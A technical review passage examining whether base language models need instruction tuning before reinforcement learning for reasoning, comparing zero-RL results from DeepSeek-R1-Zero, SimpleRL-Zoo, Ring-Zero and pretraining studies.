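1. The software inserts a problem into a fixed text, which describes a conversation where an assistant first reasons and then answers, with each part inside its own pair of tags. The base model continues this text.
2. The model writes 16 responses to the problem at temperature 1.
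3. A program checks each final answer against the known one, or runs the code against test cases. It also checks the tags. The two checks carry equal weight in the reward r.
4. The algorithm, GRPO, turns each reward into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆).
5. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

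GRPO keeps each update small by maximizing the average of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1−ε, 1+ε)Aᵢ), where ρᵢ is the response's new probability divided by its old one. Once ρᵢ is more than ε away from 1 in the favoured direction, moving it further doesn't increase the objective. A small penalty also discourages large drift from a recent copy of the model. Each update uses 512 responses to 32 problems.

Suppose the reward depends only on correctness and 4 of the 16 answers are right. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in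 16 attempts and a 47% chance in 64.

The reward for tags teaches the model the layout even on problems it can't solve. When all the answers are wrong but only some responses have the right tags, those responses score above the group's average. Zero RL can therefore teach some of what instruction tuning normally teaches.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the stages of R1

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was the first large demonstration of reinforcement learning directly from a base model. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. Over 10,400 steps, its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting over 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward had no term for length. Both length and accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the token limit to 65,536.

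The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. Guo and colleagues attribute the mixing to a base model trained mostly on those two languages. The reward checked only answers and tags, so it did not penalize switching languages. The model also did poorly at writing and open-ended questions, which the reinforcement learning had not covered.

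DeepSeek built its public model, R1, in several stages to fix these problems. The scores at each checkpoint seem at first to show a trade-off between following instructions and reasoning:

| Checkpoint | Most recent stage | IFEval | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL from the base model | 46.6% | 77.9% | 75.8% | 1444 |
| R1-Dev1 | Cold start | 71.7% | 59.0% | 66.1% | 1534 |
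| R1-Dev2 | RL on reasoning | 72.0% | 74.0% | 70.7% | 1687 |
| R1-Dev3 | SFT on reasoning and general data | 78.1% | 78.1% | 71.2% | 1746 |
| R1 | RL on reasoning and general requests | 83.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2029 |

Between the first two rows, the IFEval score rises by 25 points and the AIME score falls by 19. Guo and colleagues call the AIME drop a partial degradation and attribute it to the small size of the cold-start dataset. But Dev1 was trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base rather than from R1-Zero, with a short round of SFT and no reinforcement learning yet. This cold start raised the base model's AIME score by 43 points, from 15.6%.

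The fairer comparison is between R1-Zero and Dev2, since both have been through reinforcement learning on reasoning. Dev2 follows instructions much better but scores 3.9 points lower on AIME, or about one problem. It also scores 73.9% on the 2024 Chinese national olympiad, against 88.1% for R1-Zero, though it is much better at programming. The final R1 leads R1-Zero by 37 points on IFEval and by 2 on AIME. General instruction following and competition mathematics were therefore largely separate skills in these models.

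DeepSeek drew the cold-start examples from its zero-RL model, R1-Zero, by sampling solutions and keeping the correct, readable ones. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. Guo and colleagues describe the motive as "primarily product-driven", saying that users prefer reasoning they can follow.

### Ten smaller base models

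DeepSeek-V3-Base is far larger than the models most researchers can train, and smaller models might need more help. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran zero RL on ten base models from four developers, training each on about 8,000 problems with eight responses per problem.

| Base model | Average of six mathematics tests | AIME 2024, 32 samples | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.3% → 18.6% | 0.0% → 0.2% | 13.5% → 21.8% |
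| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 22.0% | 0.2% → 0.2% | 16.1% → 25.1% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% → 29.2% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 11.5% → 16.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% → 49.6% | 0.5% → 13.1% | 17.4% → 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1% → 20.9% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 9.6% → 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.5% → 36.1% | 0.1% → 4.2% | 15.2% → 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% → 55.2% | 0.3% → 15.6% | 21.3% → 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2% → 59.5% | 8.6% → 24.0% | 14.1% → 17.0% |
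| Qwen2.5-14B | 43.2% → 56.8% | 3.4% → 14.2% | 22.9% → 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% → 61.9% | 4.5% → 27.2% | 24.6% → 31.2% |

All ten models improved on average. The AIME gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers sampled at temperature 1.0, which hurts untrained base models most. IFEval scores also rose in every case, even though the training was all mathematics. But they stayed low. After training, Qwen2.5-32B solved 27% of AIME problems but satisfied less than a third of IFEval's prompts.

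Llama-3.1-8B made no progress on AIME. The lack of instruction tuning probably wasn't the reason, since the same base model reached 53.8% when Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on traces from gpt-oss. More likely, the model almost never solved hard problems by itself, and eight attempts at easy ones provided little training signal for reinforcement learning. Harder problems didn't help weak models either. The hardest of three training sets contained problems from levels 3 to 5 of MATH's five difficulty levels. Mistral-7B rarely earned a reward on this set and its training collapsed, while Qwen2.5-7B did best on the same data.

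Sampling more responses per problem also helped Mistral-Small-24B. Using 32 instead of 8 added about 6 points after 100 steps, and training with 1 or 4 was unstable.

Longer responses didn't always contain better reasoning. Mistral-7B's responses grew into incoherent text in several languages, and most of the model's improvement came from grade-school problems. Mistral-Small-24B changed more meaningfully, with the share of its responses that checked a result or backtracked rising from almost zero to about half. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from about 300 tokens to over 1,200, which is still short for a reasoning model. These experiments are therefore better evidence that zero RL improves accuracy than that it produces reliable reasoning over many thousands of tokens.

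In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on 90,000 problems and let responses grow to 20,000 tokens. The model's AIME 2024 score went from 2.1% to 37.1% and was still rising when they stopped. They also gave Qwen2.5-7B and its instruct version the same kind of training and report that the two followed a similar trend.

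### Instruction tuning before reinforcement learning

Zeng and colleagues also ran an experiment very close to the one that the precondition claim calls for. They took one base model, Mistral-Small-24B, and fine-tuned it on OpenHermes-2.5, a widely used general instruction dataset. They saved copies after different numbers of steps and put each through the same reinforcement learning. One pass through the dataset took nearly 800 steps. These are the best results within 100 iterations of reinforcement learning:

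| Instruction-tuning steps | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6% | 16.7% | 49.6% |
| 10 | 69.4% | 10.4% | 48.2% |
| 20 | 65.2% | 6.7% | 44.6% |
| 200 | 59.0% | 2.1% | 38.9% |
| 1,000 | 48.8% | 2.5% | 34.4% |
| 4,000 | 52.0% | 2.1% | 34.0% |

Instruction tuning for 200 steps lowered the MATH500 score by almost 12 points, far more than noise would explain. If base models needed instruction tuning before they could learn to reason, more of it should have helped, at least at first. The untuned model's AIME figure comes from a single run, but its average over 32 samples, 13.1%, is still the best result in the column.

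This result comes from one base model, one instruction dataset and a short run of reinforcement learning. The instruction-tuned copies might have caught up with more training, or done better with a lower learning rate. The similar trends for the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B suggest that the result doesn't hold for every instruct model. Still, it shows that instruction tuning can leave a model worse at learning to reason.

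The likely reason is the style of the responses. In a companion experiment, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on about 15,000 short mathematics solutions. The fine-tuned model started with higher accuracy but improved less during reinforcement learning than the untuned model, and it less often checked its work or backtracked. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that appears in the samples, and a model trained to answer briefly rarely tries a second approach.

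Yeo and colleagues saw something similar with Llama-3.1-8B. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on MATH500 by more than 3 points after SFT on long reasoning traces, but barely changed it after SFT on short solutions.

### A trillion-parameter test

The largest zero-RL experiment is Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, which Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained from a base model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active for each token. They also trained a 104-billion-parameter model with 7.4 billion active. The full recipe has four stages:

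1. Reinforcement learning starts from the base model, with rewards for correct answers and correct format. The token limit begins at 4,000 and doubles every 800 steps until it reaches 64,000. Every token counts equally in the update, so long correct responses have more influence than short ones.
2. In self-distillation, the trained model answers each problem several times. The researchers keep the shortest correct response and have the model remove redundant parts. They then go back to the original base model and fine-tune it on these traces.
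3. A second round of reinforcement learning continues from there. It divides each response's contribution by its length, which stops responses from growing without limit.
4. A third round trains the model at three token limits, each with its own system prompt, so that users can choose how long it reasons.

Only the first stage is strictly zero RL. The second is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of a base model on requests and responses, although no human or other model wrote the responses. Tang and colleagues accurately describe the whole process as free of human-annotated data, but it still includes SFT.

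| Model and stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104B, first RL | 71.2% | 65.3% | 50.3% | – |
| 1T, first RL | 89.1% | 84.2% | 66.2% | 59.3% |
| 1T, self-distillation | 92.3% | 88.1% | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| 1T, second RL | 93.5% | 92.5% | 78.1% | 72.7% |
| 1T, third RL (longest setting) | 93.2% | 91.4% | 78.4% | 72.7% |

(HMMT is a university-run high-school competition, and IMOAnswerBench contains olympiad-level problems with short answers.)

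The second row matters most for the claim that instruction tuning must come first. A base model trained with reinforcement learning and no SFT solved 84% of the AIME 2026 problems on a single try, averaged over 64 runs. The later stages raised scores most on the harder tests, but the finished model still trailed the strongest models in the comparison, such as GPT-5.5, which scored 98.3% on AIME 2026 and 91.4% on IMOAnswerBench.

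Size made a large difference. The trillion-parameter model reached 89% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while the smaller one reached 72% after 5,200. The smaller model also needed an extra hand-designed reward to structure its reasoning and check its results, which the larger one did without it. This fits the version of the claim in which only smaller models need help, although the help here was a reward, not instruction tuning.

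During the first stage, pass@1024 rose for a while and then levelled off, whereas pass@1 kept climbing. Tang and colleagues conclude that in zero RL the model first learns ways to solve new problems and then uses them more consistently, so each side of the dispute over coverage is right about part of the training. The early rise in pass@1024 could also have come from learning the response format, without any new reasoning, because a base model that seldom finishes its responses or puts its answers in the required format will fail some problems for that reason alone.

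### How good the trillion-parameter model's reasoning is

Tang and colleagues evaluated the model's reasoning in three ways. An AI judge compared its traces on 90 AIME problems with those of four other models, including GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, and found its traces the easiest to follow. On problems that all five models solved, its correct responses averaged 6,368 tokens, less than half the average of any other model. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 100,000 of its traces. The resulting model scored 78.4, compared with 72.6 for DeepSeek's version trained on 800,000 examples.

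These results don't show that zero RL alone produces clear reasoning. Tang and colleagues say that applying it straightforwardly gives poorly structured, repetitive traces, and self-distillation selects short traces and trims them. The fine-tuning result may also have arisen simply because the teacher solves more problems than DeepSeek-R1.

The judge was told to ignore whether the final answer was right, and a readable trace can still be wrong. In one example that the paper presents as good reasoning, a bride takes a step towards a church for each red rose and a step away for each white one, with ten of each in random order. In the trace, she enters if she reaches position +10. That would require all ten red roses to come first, which has a 1 in 184,756 chance. The trace then uses a formula for getting at least one step ahead and gives the expected answer, 10/11. The printed excerpt doesn't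 resolve this contradiction.

### Learning the format and learning to stop

Zero RL needs answers that a program can find, and a base model's inexperience with instructions could do the most harm here. Strict format rules can ruin a training run. Zeng and colleagues tried a reward of −1 for any response that didn't put its final answer in a box, so a correct answer outside the box scored below a wrong one inside it. Llama-3.1-8B's responses became longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B could already follow the rule, but its accuracy still fell later in training.

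They gave the weaker models a prompt that only said to think step by step, because more complicated instructions produced a lot of irrelevant text early in training. Chen, Min and colleagues likewise found that Qwen2.5-1.5B learned better with a short prompt than with a detailed description of how to reason, while the 7-billion-parameter model did about equally well with either.

Stronger base models can pick up a required format quickly. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave the model 1 point if the text inside its answer tags was correct and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for format. It found that the Qwen2.5 base models often used the tags correctly from the start, and soon did so in almost all of their responses. Hu and colleagues trained the models with PPO, an older algorithm in which a second network estimates how well a partly written response will turn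 out.

A rule can also be too loose. Tang and colleagues tested two rules on their 104-billion-parameter model. The looser rule required only tags around the reasoning. Responses grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat, because the model had learned to add endless garbled text after its answer. The stricter rule also required tags around the answer, and the response had to end immediately after the last tag. Because only responses that ended there earned credit, the model learned to stop after its answer.

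The base model in the Path-Lock Expert study seems to have had the same fault, which Tang and colleagues fixed by rewarding the model for stopping. A reward can't teach a format that the model never produces. A demanding rule is therefore harmful unless the model already meets it occasionally, which may be why the same kind of rule helped one project and ruined a run in another.

### Zero RL compared with a cold start

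Yeo and colleagues compared zero RL with a cold start followed by reinforcement learning. Both runs began from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the cold start used traces from QwQ-32B-Preview:

| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro (1,000 questions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 13.3% | 17.1% | 2.4% | 21.2% |
| Zero RL | 77.4% | 23.3% | 43.5% | 19.7% | 41.0% |
| Reasoning SFT only | 84.0% | 24.4% | 42.2% | 38.5% | 47.3% |
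| Reasoning SFT, then RL | 85.9% | 26.9% | 45.4% | 40.6% | 49.7% |

The cold start led by 8.7 points on average, but more than half of that came from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. The untrained model scored 2.4% on that test, well below chance, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Without MMLU-Pro, the average lead falls to 4.7 points, and the lead on AIME is about one problem.

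The two runs differed in more than the cold start. The zero-RL run had a limit of 4,096 tokens and a simple right-or-wrong reward, while the cold-start run allowed much longer responses and used a reward that took length into account. In the zero-RL run, responses never became longer than the base model's, and words associated with reflection became no more common. The zero-RL run improved accuracy without producing long chains of thought, so it's a weak test of whether zero RL can produce them.

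DeepSeek's results show the opposite on mathematics but the same on programming, so neither method consistently achieves higher final accuracy. A cold start's clearest advantage is that it needs less training. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples brought DeepSeek-V3-Base to 59% on AIME 2024, whereas R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million responses in training to reach 78%. Tang and colleagues' smaller model scored 86.2% on the same test after fine-tuning on traces from a first-stage model, apparently the larger one, compared with 71.2% after its own zero RL. Chen, Min and colleagues also found that a cold start on 50,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 let Qwen2.5-7B reach good results sooner.

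Fine-tuning on examples first reduces the amount of reinforcement learning needed only if the examples come from a good teacher. When Chen, Min and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 5,000 synthetic examples built to display various reasoning patterns, its score on 500 MATH problems fell from 47.0% to 19.7%, and it then needed many more steps of reinforcement learning to catch up. DeepSeek had to run zero RL first to get its examples.

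Comparing training steps can be misleading because the number of responses per step varies. Open-Reasoner-Zero beat DeepSeek's zero-RL model from the same 32-billion-parameter base in a tenth as many steps, but it used 8,192 responses per step. DeepSeek used 512 per step for the full-sized R1-Zero.

A cold start doesn't guarantee stable training. In Yeo and colleagues' experiments, models that had learned from long traces wrote longer and longer responses during reinforcement learning until they overran the token limit, and accuracy collapsed. Training became stable only with a reward that favoured short correct answers over long ones and a penalty for repetition, neither of which their zero-RL run needed.

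Zero RL can also fail for reasons unrelated to the base model. Labs usually generate responses with one program and compute updates with another, and rounding makes the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In Tang and colleagues' tests, this mismatch ended a standard run within about 800 steps, and correcting for it kept training stable. Missing instruction tuning is therefore only one of several possible causes when a run from a base model collapses, as in the PEARL study.

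A cold start helps most with readability, which is why DeepSeek used one. Reinforcement learning can also improve readability directly. During R1's training, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, though this slightly reduced accuracy.

### What remains of the precondition claim

DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the first stage of Ring-2.5-1T-Zero are counterexamples to the claim that reliable long reasoning strictly requires instruction tuning, even if SFT on reasoning traces counts as instruction tuning. The one reservation is that their pretraining data may have contained questions with worked answers.

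Small models, or models trained on small budgets, may still need instruction tuning first. With reinforcement learning directly from base models, the scores above 75% on AIME 2024 come from models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, while Hu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model reached about 48%. But nobody has shown that general instruction tuning would close that gap, and with Mistral-Small-24B it widened the gap. There is better evidence that training on reasoning traces helps small models.

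It also remains plausible that early supervised training is useful but replaceable. The evidence concerns cold starts on long reasoning traces, which greatly reduce the amount of reinforcement learning needed when a good teacher is available. It doesn't extend to general instruction data, and training on short answers can do harm.

These experiments best fit the narrowest reading, that base models need only a few of the habits instruction tuning teaches. A model has to put its answer where the grading program can find it and then stop generating text. Strong base models learned to do both from rewards, and weaker ones did better when the researchers simplified the prompt.

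## Experiments on what the base model already learned

Those who believe instruction tuning must come first could argue that DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Ring-2.5-1T-Zero succeeded because their base models had already learned how to answer questions from instruction-like text in their pretraining data. This is hard to check because few developers publish that data. Some researchers have looked for signs of instruction-like text in the behavior of released base models, and others have pretrained new models on data they chose.

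### Answering a question or continuing it

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 questions from the MATH training set to six base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama and DeepSeek families. They first supplied only the question. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each response tried to answer the question, regardless of quality, or just continued the text.

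They then repeated the test with two templates. The R1 template is the tagged conversation that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The Qwen-Math template is a chat format with an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

The Qwen2.5 models answered every question when they saw it without a template. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered less consistently, and the R1 template made them answer more often. Liu and colleagues also measured how the prompt affects accuracy in two mathematics-specialised Qwen base models, always taking the most likely next token and stopping at 3,000 tokens:

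| Prompt | 1.5B, MATH500 | 1.5B, average of five tests | 7B, MATH500 | 7B, average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples | 50.4% | 19.7% | 61.6% | 23.8% |
| R1 template | 21.2% | 7.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-Math template | 33.0% | 24.2% | 50.6% | 26.5% |
| Question alone | 61.8% | 33.1% | 69.0% | 38.2% |

The larger model solved 69% of MATH500 from the bare questions and none with the R1 template. Alibaba used question-answer pairs from chat models when it pretrained Qwen2.5-Math. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba joined each question and its answer into continuous text, which would make a bare question the most familiar prompt. If so, these base models have already had something close to supervised fine-tuning, and the reply to zero RL is a good one for these models.

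Reinforcement learning largely recovered the accuracy lost to a bad template. The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model under each of the three prompts without worked examples, and every version averaged about 40% when trained on a suitable set of problems. The model needed a broad set of problems to reach that level with the R1 template, while training on 8,000 grade-school problems was enough to nearly double its accuracy on harder tests with the Qwen-Math template. Part of the gain in a zero-RL study can therefore come from recovering ability that the prompt had suppressed.

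DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least inclined of the six models to answer a bare question, and Liu and colleagues call it "a nearly pure base model". DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the best-known success of zero RL, started from this model. This suggests that zero RL's success does not depend on the base model already having a habit of answering questions, as Qwen2.5 does. DeepSeek-V3-Base needed only a fixed introductory text to answer more often, which is far less than instruction tuning.

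However, the test measures how a model tends to respond, not what its training data contained. A model may have read millions of worked exercises and still respond to a question by writing another one. DeepSeek-V3-Base also wrote phrases like "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning, so it had probably read some text in which people reason aloud. Its behavior weakens the reply but does not refute it.

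### Llama and Qwen under the same reinforcement learning

In a progress report on their OctoThinker project, Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B with the same zero RL setup. They used GRPO on a set of MATH problems, with 16 responses per problem and a limit of 4,096 tokens. Qwen's correct responses grew steadily longer, and its scores rose on both easy and hard tests. Llama typically gave a boxed answer immediately and then repeated itself until it reached the limit. It improved only slightly on most tests and got worse on GSM8K.

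Wang and colleagues used mid-training, a late stage of pretraining, to address Llama's tendency to answer without reasoning first and then fail to stop. Instruction tuning seems like it should prevent this fault too. Under reinforcement learning, their mid-trained Llama, OctoThinker, far outperformed the original and matched Qwen. Mid-training can therefore supply whatever Llama lacked, but this result alone doesn't show whether Llama lacked mathematics or practice at answering, because mid-training can supply both.

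Liu and colleagues came closer to separating the two with the same Llama model. Zero RL improved the original model only minimally. It helped much more after further pretraining on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web text, and also helped much more in a version trained on both FineMath and questions joined to their answers. The FineMath result suggests that a lack of mathematics was a large part of Llama's problem, but mathematical web pages contain many exercises with solutions, so this version also had extra practice with questions.

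Longer responses are weak evidence of success in such runs. The usual form of GRPO divides each response's contribution to the update by its length. It therefore penalizes each token of a 4,000-token wrong answer a tenth as much as each token of a 400-token one, so training does little to discourage long wrong answers. Liu and colleagues found that their mathematically pretrained Llama wrote longer and longer responses under ordinary GRPO, which an observer could mistake for the emergence of long reasoning. Removing both the division by length and an adjustment for problem difficulty largely stopped the growth. The length bias favors short correct responses, so it can't explain why Llama repeated itself after correct answers in the OctoThinker runs. A reward that checks only the boxed answer would explain that better, because repetition doesn't lower the reward.

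### Reinforcement learning at successive stages of pretraining

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint they ran reinforcement learning alone, SFT on worked mathematics solutions, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning, continuing every run until it converged. They tested the base checkpoints with eight worked examples in the prompt, because those checkpoints could not reliably follow an instruction to answer a question. They tested the models produced by SFT or reinforcement learning without examples.

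On grade-school problems, reinforcement learning alone worked early in pretraining. Applied to a model pretrained on only 4 billion tokens, it raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% and substantially raised pass@8 and pass@32. From 10 billion tokens onwards, it beat SFT on pass@1 and matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning, while all three methods did about equally well on pass@8 and pass@32.

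That comparison gave SFT one solution per problem. When SFT used every available solution, about 23 per problem, SFT followed by reinforcement learning had the best pass@1, and SFT alone had the best pass@8 and pass@32. Training on many varied solutions evidently teaches the model approaches it rarely produces on its own.

Before 10 billion tokens, success depended on the random seed, and the 18% comes from a favorable seed. In an unfavorable run from the same checkpoint, the model earned only the small reward for correct format on held-out problems, and its pass@1 hardly moved. Because learning the format barely improved its accuracy, the base model must have lacked more than format at this early point in pretraining.

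On the harder MATH problems, however, reinforcement learning alone improved the model but stayed behind SFT followed by reinforcement learning, no matter how long the model had been pretrained. To close the gap, Bansal and colleagues tried a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, pretrained on the same data. It started from higher scores but gained no more from reinforcement learning, and the gap remained. When they instead added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the small model's pretraining, reinforcement learning alone matched SFT alone and came closer to SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

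The pretraining mix included FLAN, a collection of language tasks written as instructions with answers, so the early success on GSM8K can't refute the reply to zero RL. But reinforcement learning alone fell short on MATH even with FLAN in the mix, so general instruction data was not enough there. The extra text that helped included at least 1.1 billion tokens of worked solutions to MATH-style problems, which gave the model practice with the kind of question in the test as well as mathematical knowledge.

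The study provides weaker evidence about long reasoning because responses were limited to 2,048 tokens. The SFT stage also taught worked mathematics rather than general instruction following, so the gap on MATH is evidence for learning from worked solutions first.

Bansal and colleagues also dispute the idea that reinforcement learning only concentrates probability on what a model can already do. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning alone raised both pass@1 and pass@32, whereas after SFT it raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that the SFT stage causes the loss of coverage. However, Yue and colleagues also saw a loss in models trained by zero RL. In some cases it appeared only with hundreds of attempts per problem, so a test that stops at 32 could easily miss it.

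### Reasoning data from the start of pretraining

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) worked on a larger scale, pretraining four 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. One model trained only on a general corpus of web text, mathematics and code. For the other three, a fifth of the data was reasoning problems with answers, from sets the researchers call "instruction-tuning (SFT-style)" data. The small set contains the 1.2 million long reasoning traces used to train OpenThinker3-7B. The broad set has 336 billion tokens of varied quality, covering mathematics, code, science and general reasoning.

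The researchers then fine-tuned all four models on the long traces. The mathematics tests after fine-tuning include AIME, so the two mathematics columns aren't directly comparable:

| Reasoning data in pretraining | Mathematics, before SFT | Mathematics, after SFT | IFEval, after SFT | Average of four areas, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 42.8% | 30.6% | 29.9% |
| Small set of long traces | 52.6% | 50.5% | 34.1% | 37.3% |
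| Broad set | 75.6% | 60.8% | 46.8% | 46.7% |
| Both | 72.4% | 64.7% | 49.8% | 51.0% |

The small and broad sets filled the same share of pretraining, but the small set raised the first mathematics score by 5 points and the broad set by 28. The variety and amount of material probably explain the difference, since training must have repeated the small set many times to fill 200 billion tokens. The question-answer format can't explain it, because both sets use that format.

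The advantage lasted through reinforcement learning, after which the model pretrained on both sets averaged 56.7% on eight tests, compared with 37.9% for the model without reasoning data. On AIME 2024, they scored 45.2% and 12.3%, respectively.

Some of the gap may come from unusable answers. Right after pretraining, the model without reasoning data averaged 47.1% on two broad multiple-choice tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, with five worked examples in the prompt. After all its later training, it averaged 38.9%. The later training may have erased some of its knowledge, but poorly formatted answers could cause the same drop.

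Akter and colleagues conclude that later fine-tuning cannot fully make up for missing reasoning data in pretraining. They tested this by doubling the fine-tuning data for the model pretrained without reasoning data. Its average score rose to 34.0%, still 3 points below the weakest of the other models, and in mathematics the gap shrank to 2.5 points. But doubling is a modest increase compared with the 200 billion tokens of reasoning data the other models had trained on, so a much longer round of fine-tuning might have closed the gap.

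Another of their comparisons separates instruction following from reasoning. They fine-tuned each of the three models pretrained with reasoning data on different sets. Fine-tuning on the broad set led to better instruction following than fine-tuning on the long traces (an average of 54.6% versus 43.6% on IFEval), but much worse mathematics (32.3% versus 58.7%). Every model went through SFT, though, so the study can't show whether reinforcement learning alone would have worked.

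### Chess without instructions

Pretraining on chess games involves no language and therefore no instructions. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, written in a vocabulary of 81 tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on puzzles with reasoning traces. Each trace lists several possible continuations, sampled from a pretrained model and arranged as a tree, and then gives the chosen line of play. After fine-tuning, they used reinforcement learning and rewarded a model only if it found every move of the solution.

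The pretraining loss on human games was an excellent guide to pass@1 after reinforcement learning. The strength of the rank correlation between them rose from 0.93 to 0.99 as the amount of reinforcement learning increased. Shen and colleagues summarize the pattern in a formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

R is pass@1 after reinforcement learning, L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C₀ is a fixed reference value of C. The first term is the score when C = C₀. g is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in C, and it depends more on T than on N. The formula applies only while scores are rising.

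These models learned to write out and compare lines of play without any instructions in words, which is good evidence that this kind of search does not require general instruction following. But chess puzzles all pose the same task, so a model never has to work out what someone is asking. Fine-tuning on puzzles with solutions also counts as instruction tuning under the broad definition, and the researchers did not try reinforcement learning without that fine-tuning.

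They repeated the experiment in mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter language model, using 14 checkpoints taken between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pretraining. Each checkpoint went through SFT on worked solutions and then reinforcement learning. Lower pretraining loss again predicted higher pass@1, and longer pretraining predicted faster improvement. Here, however, 30% of the pretraining text came from the Olmo 3 mid-training corpus, which contains instruction data. The later checkpoints had trained on more instructions as well as more mathematics, so we can't tell from the correlation which of them mattered.

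### Where "wait" comes from

Reasoning models often write "wait" before they reconsider a step, and the word can serve as a marker for what a model has picked up from its data. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted it in the responses of 120 models and checkpoints. These are some of their results on MATH500:

| Training | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens after |
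|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, zero RL | 10.8% | 91.4% | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, zero RL | 21.4% | 75.8% | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Olmo 3 7B, mid-training | 0.1% | 35.7% | 0.04 | 4.03 |
| Olmo 3 7B, zero RL | 52.3% | 84.9% | 5.07 | 12.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, reasoning SFT | 35.8% | 89.5% | under 0.01 | 3.25 |

In 18 zero-RL runs from base models that hardly used the word, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet 17 of the 18 trained models still hardly used it. Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote it 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. Similar phrases, such as "hmm" and "let me check", did not replace it. But after reasoning SFT, 13 of 14 models from such bases adopted the word. Olmo 3 began using it during mid-training, which included reasoning traces.

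Open-Reasoner-Zero's rise from 10.8% to 91.4% overstates how much the model learned. Kou and colleagues tested the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with Open-Reasoner-Zero's template and note that the base model scores low with it. In the last row of the table, the same base model starts at 35.8%, though other settings may also have differed. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B base model.

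A base model may stray from the problem or put its answer where the grader can't find it if the prompt is a scripted conversation with special tags that looks unlike the question-answer text in its pretraining. With the R1 template, which also asks for tags, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fell from 69.0% to zero. Reinforcement learning did improve Open-Reasoner-Zero's mathematics, but perhaps more than half of the 81-point rise came from overcoming an unsuitable prompt.

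Olmo 3's low score before mid-training probably has a similar explanation. The model solved 0.1% of MATH500 in this test, but its developers reported an average of 23.5 on mathematics tests at the same stage. The tests and prompts differ, but apparently the early checkpoint could solve some problems and seldom gave a usable answer here. Mid-training therefore seems to have taught it both to give usable answers and to do more mathematics, as assumed in the reply to zero RL.

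The model did not need the word "wait" to be accurate. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces full of "wait", after which it used the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model never used the word in 3 million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word disappeared even when they raised the token limit, so truncation was not the cause.

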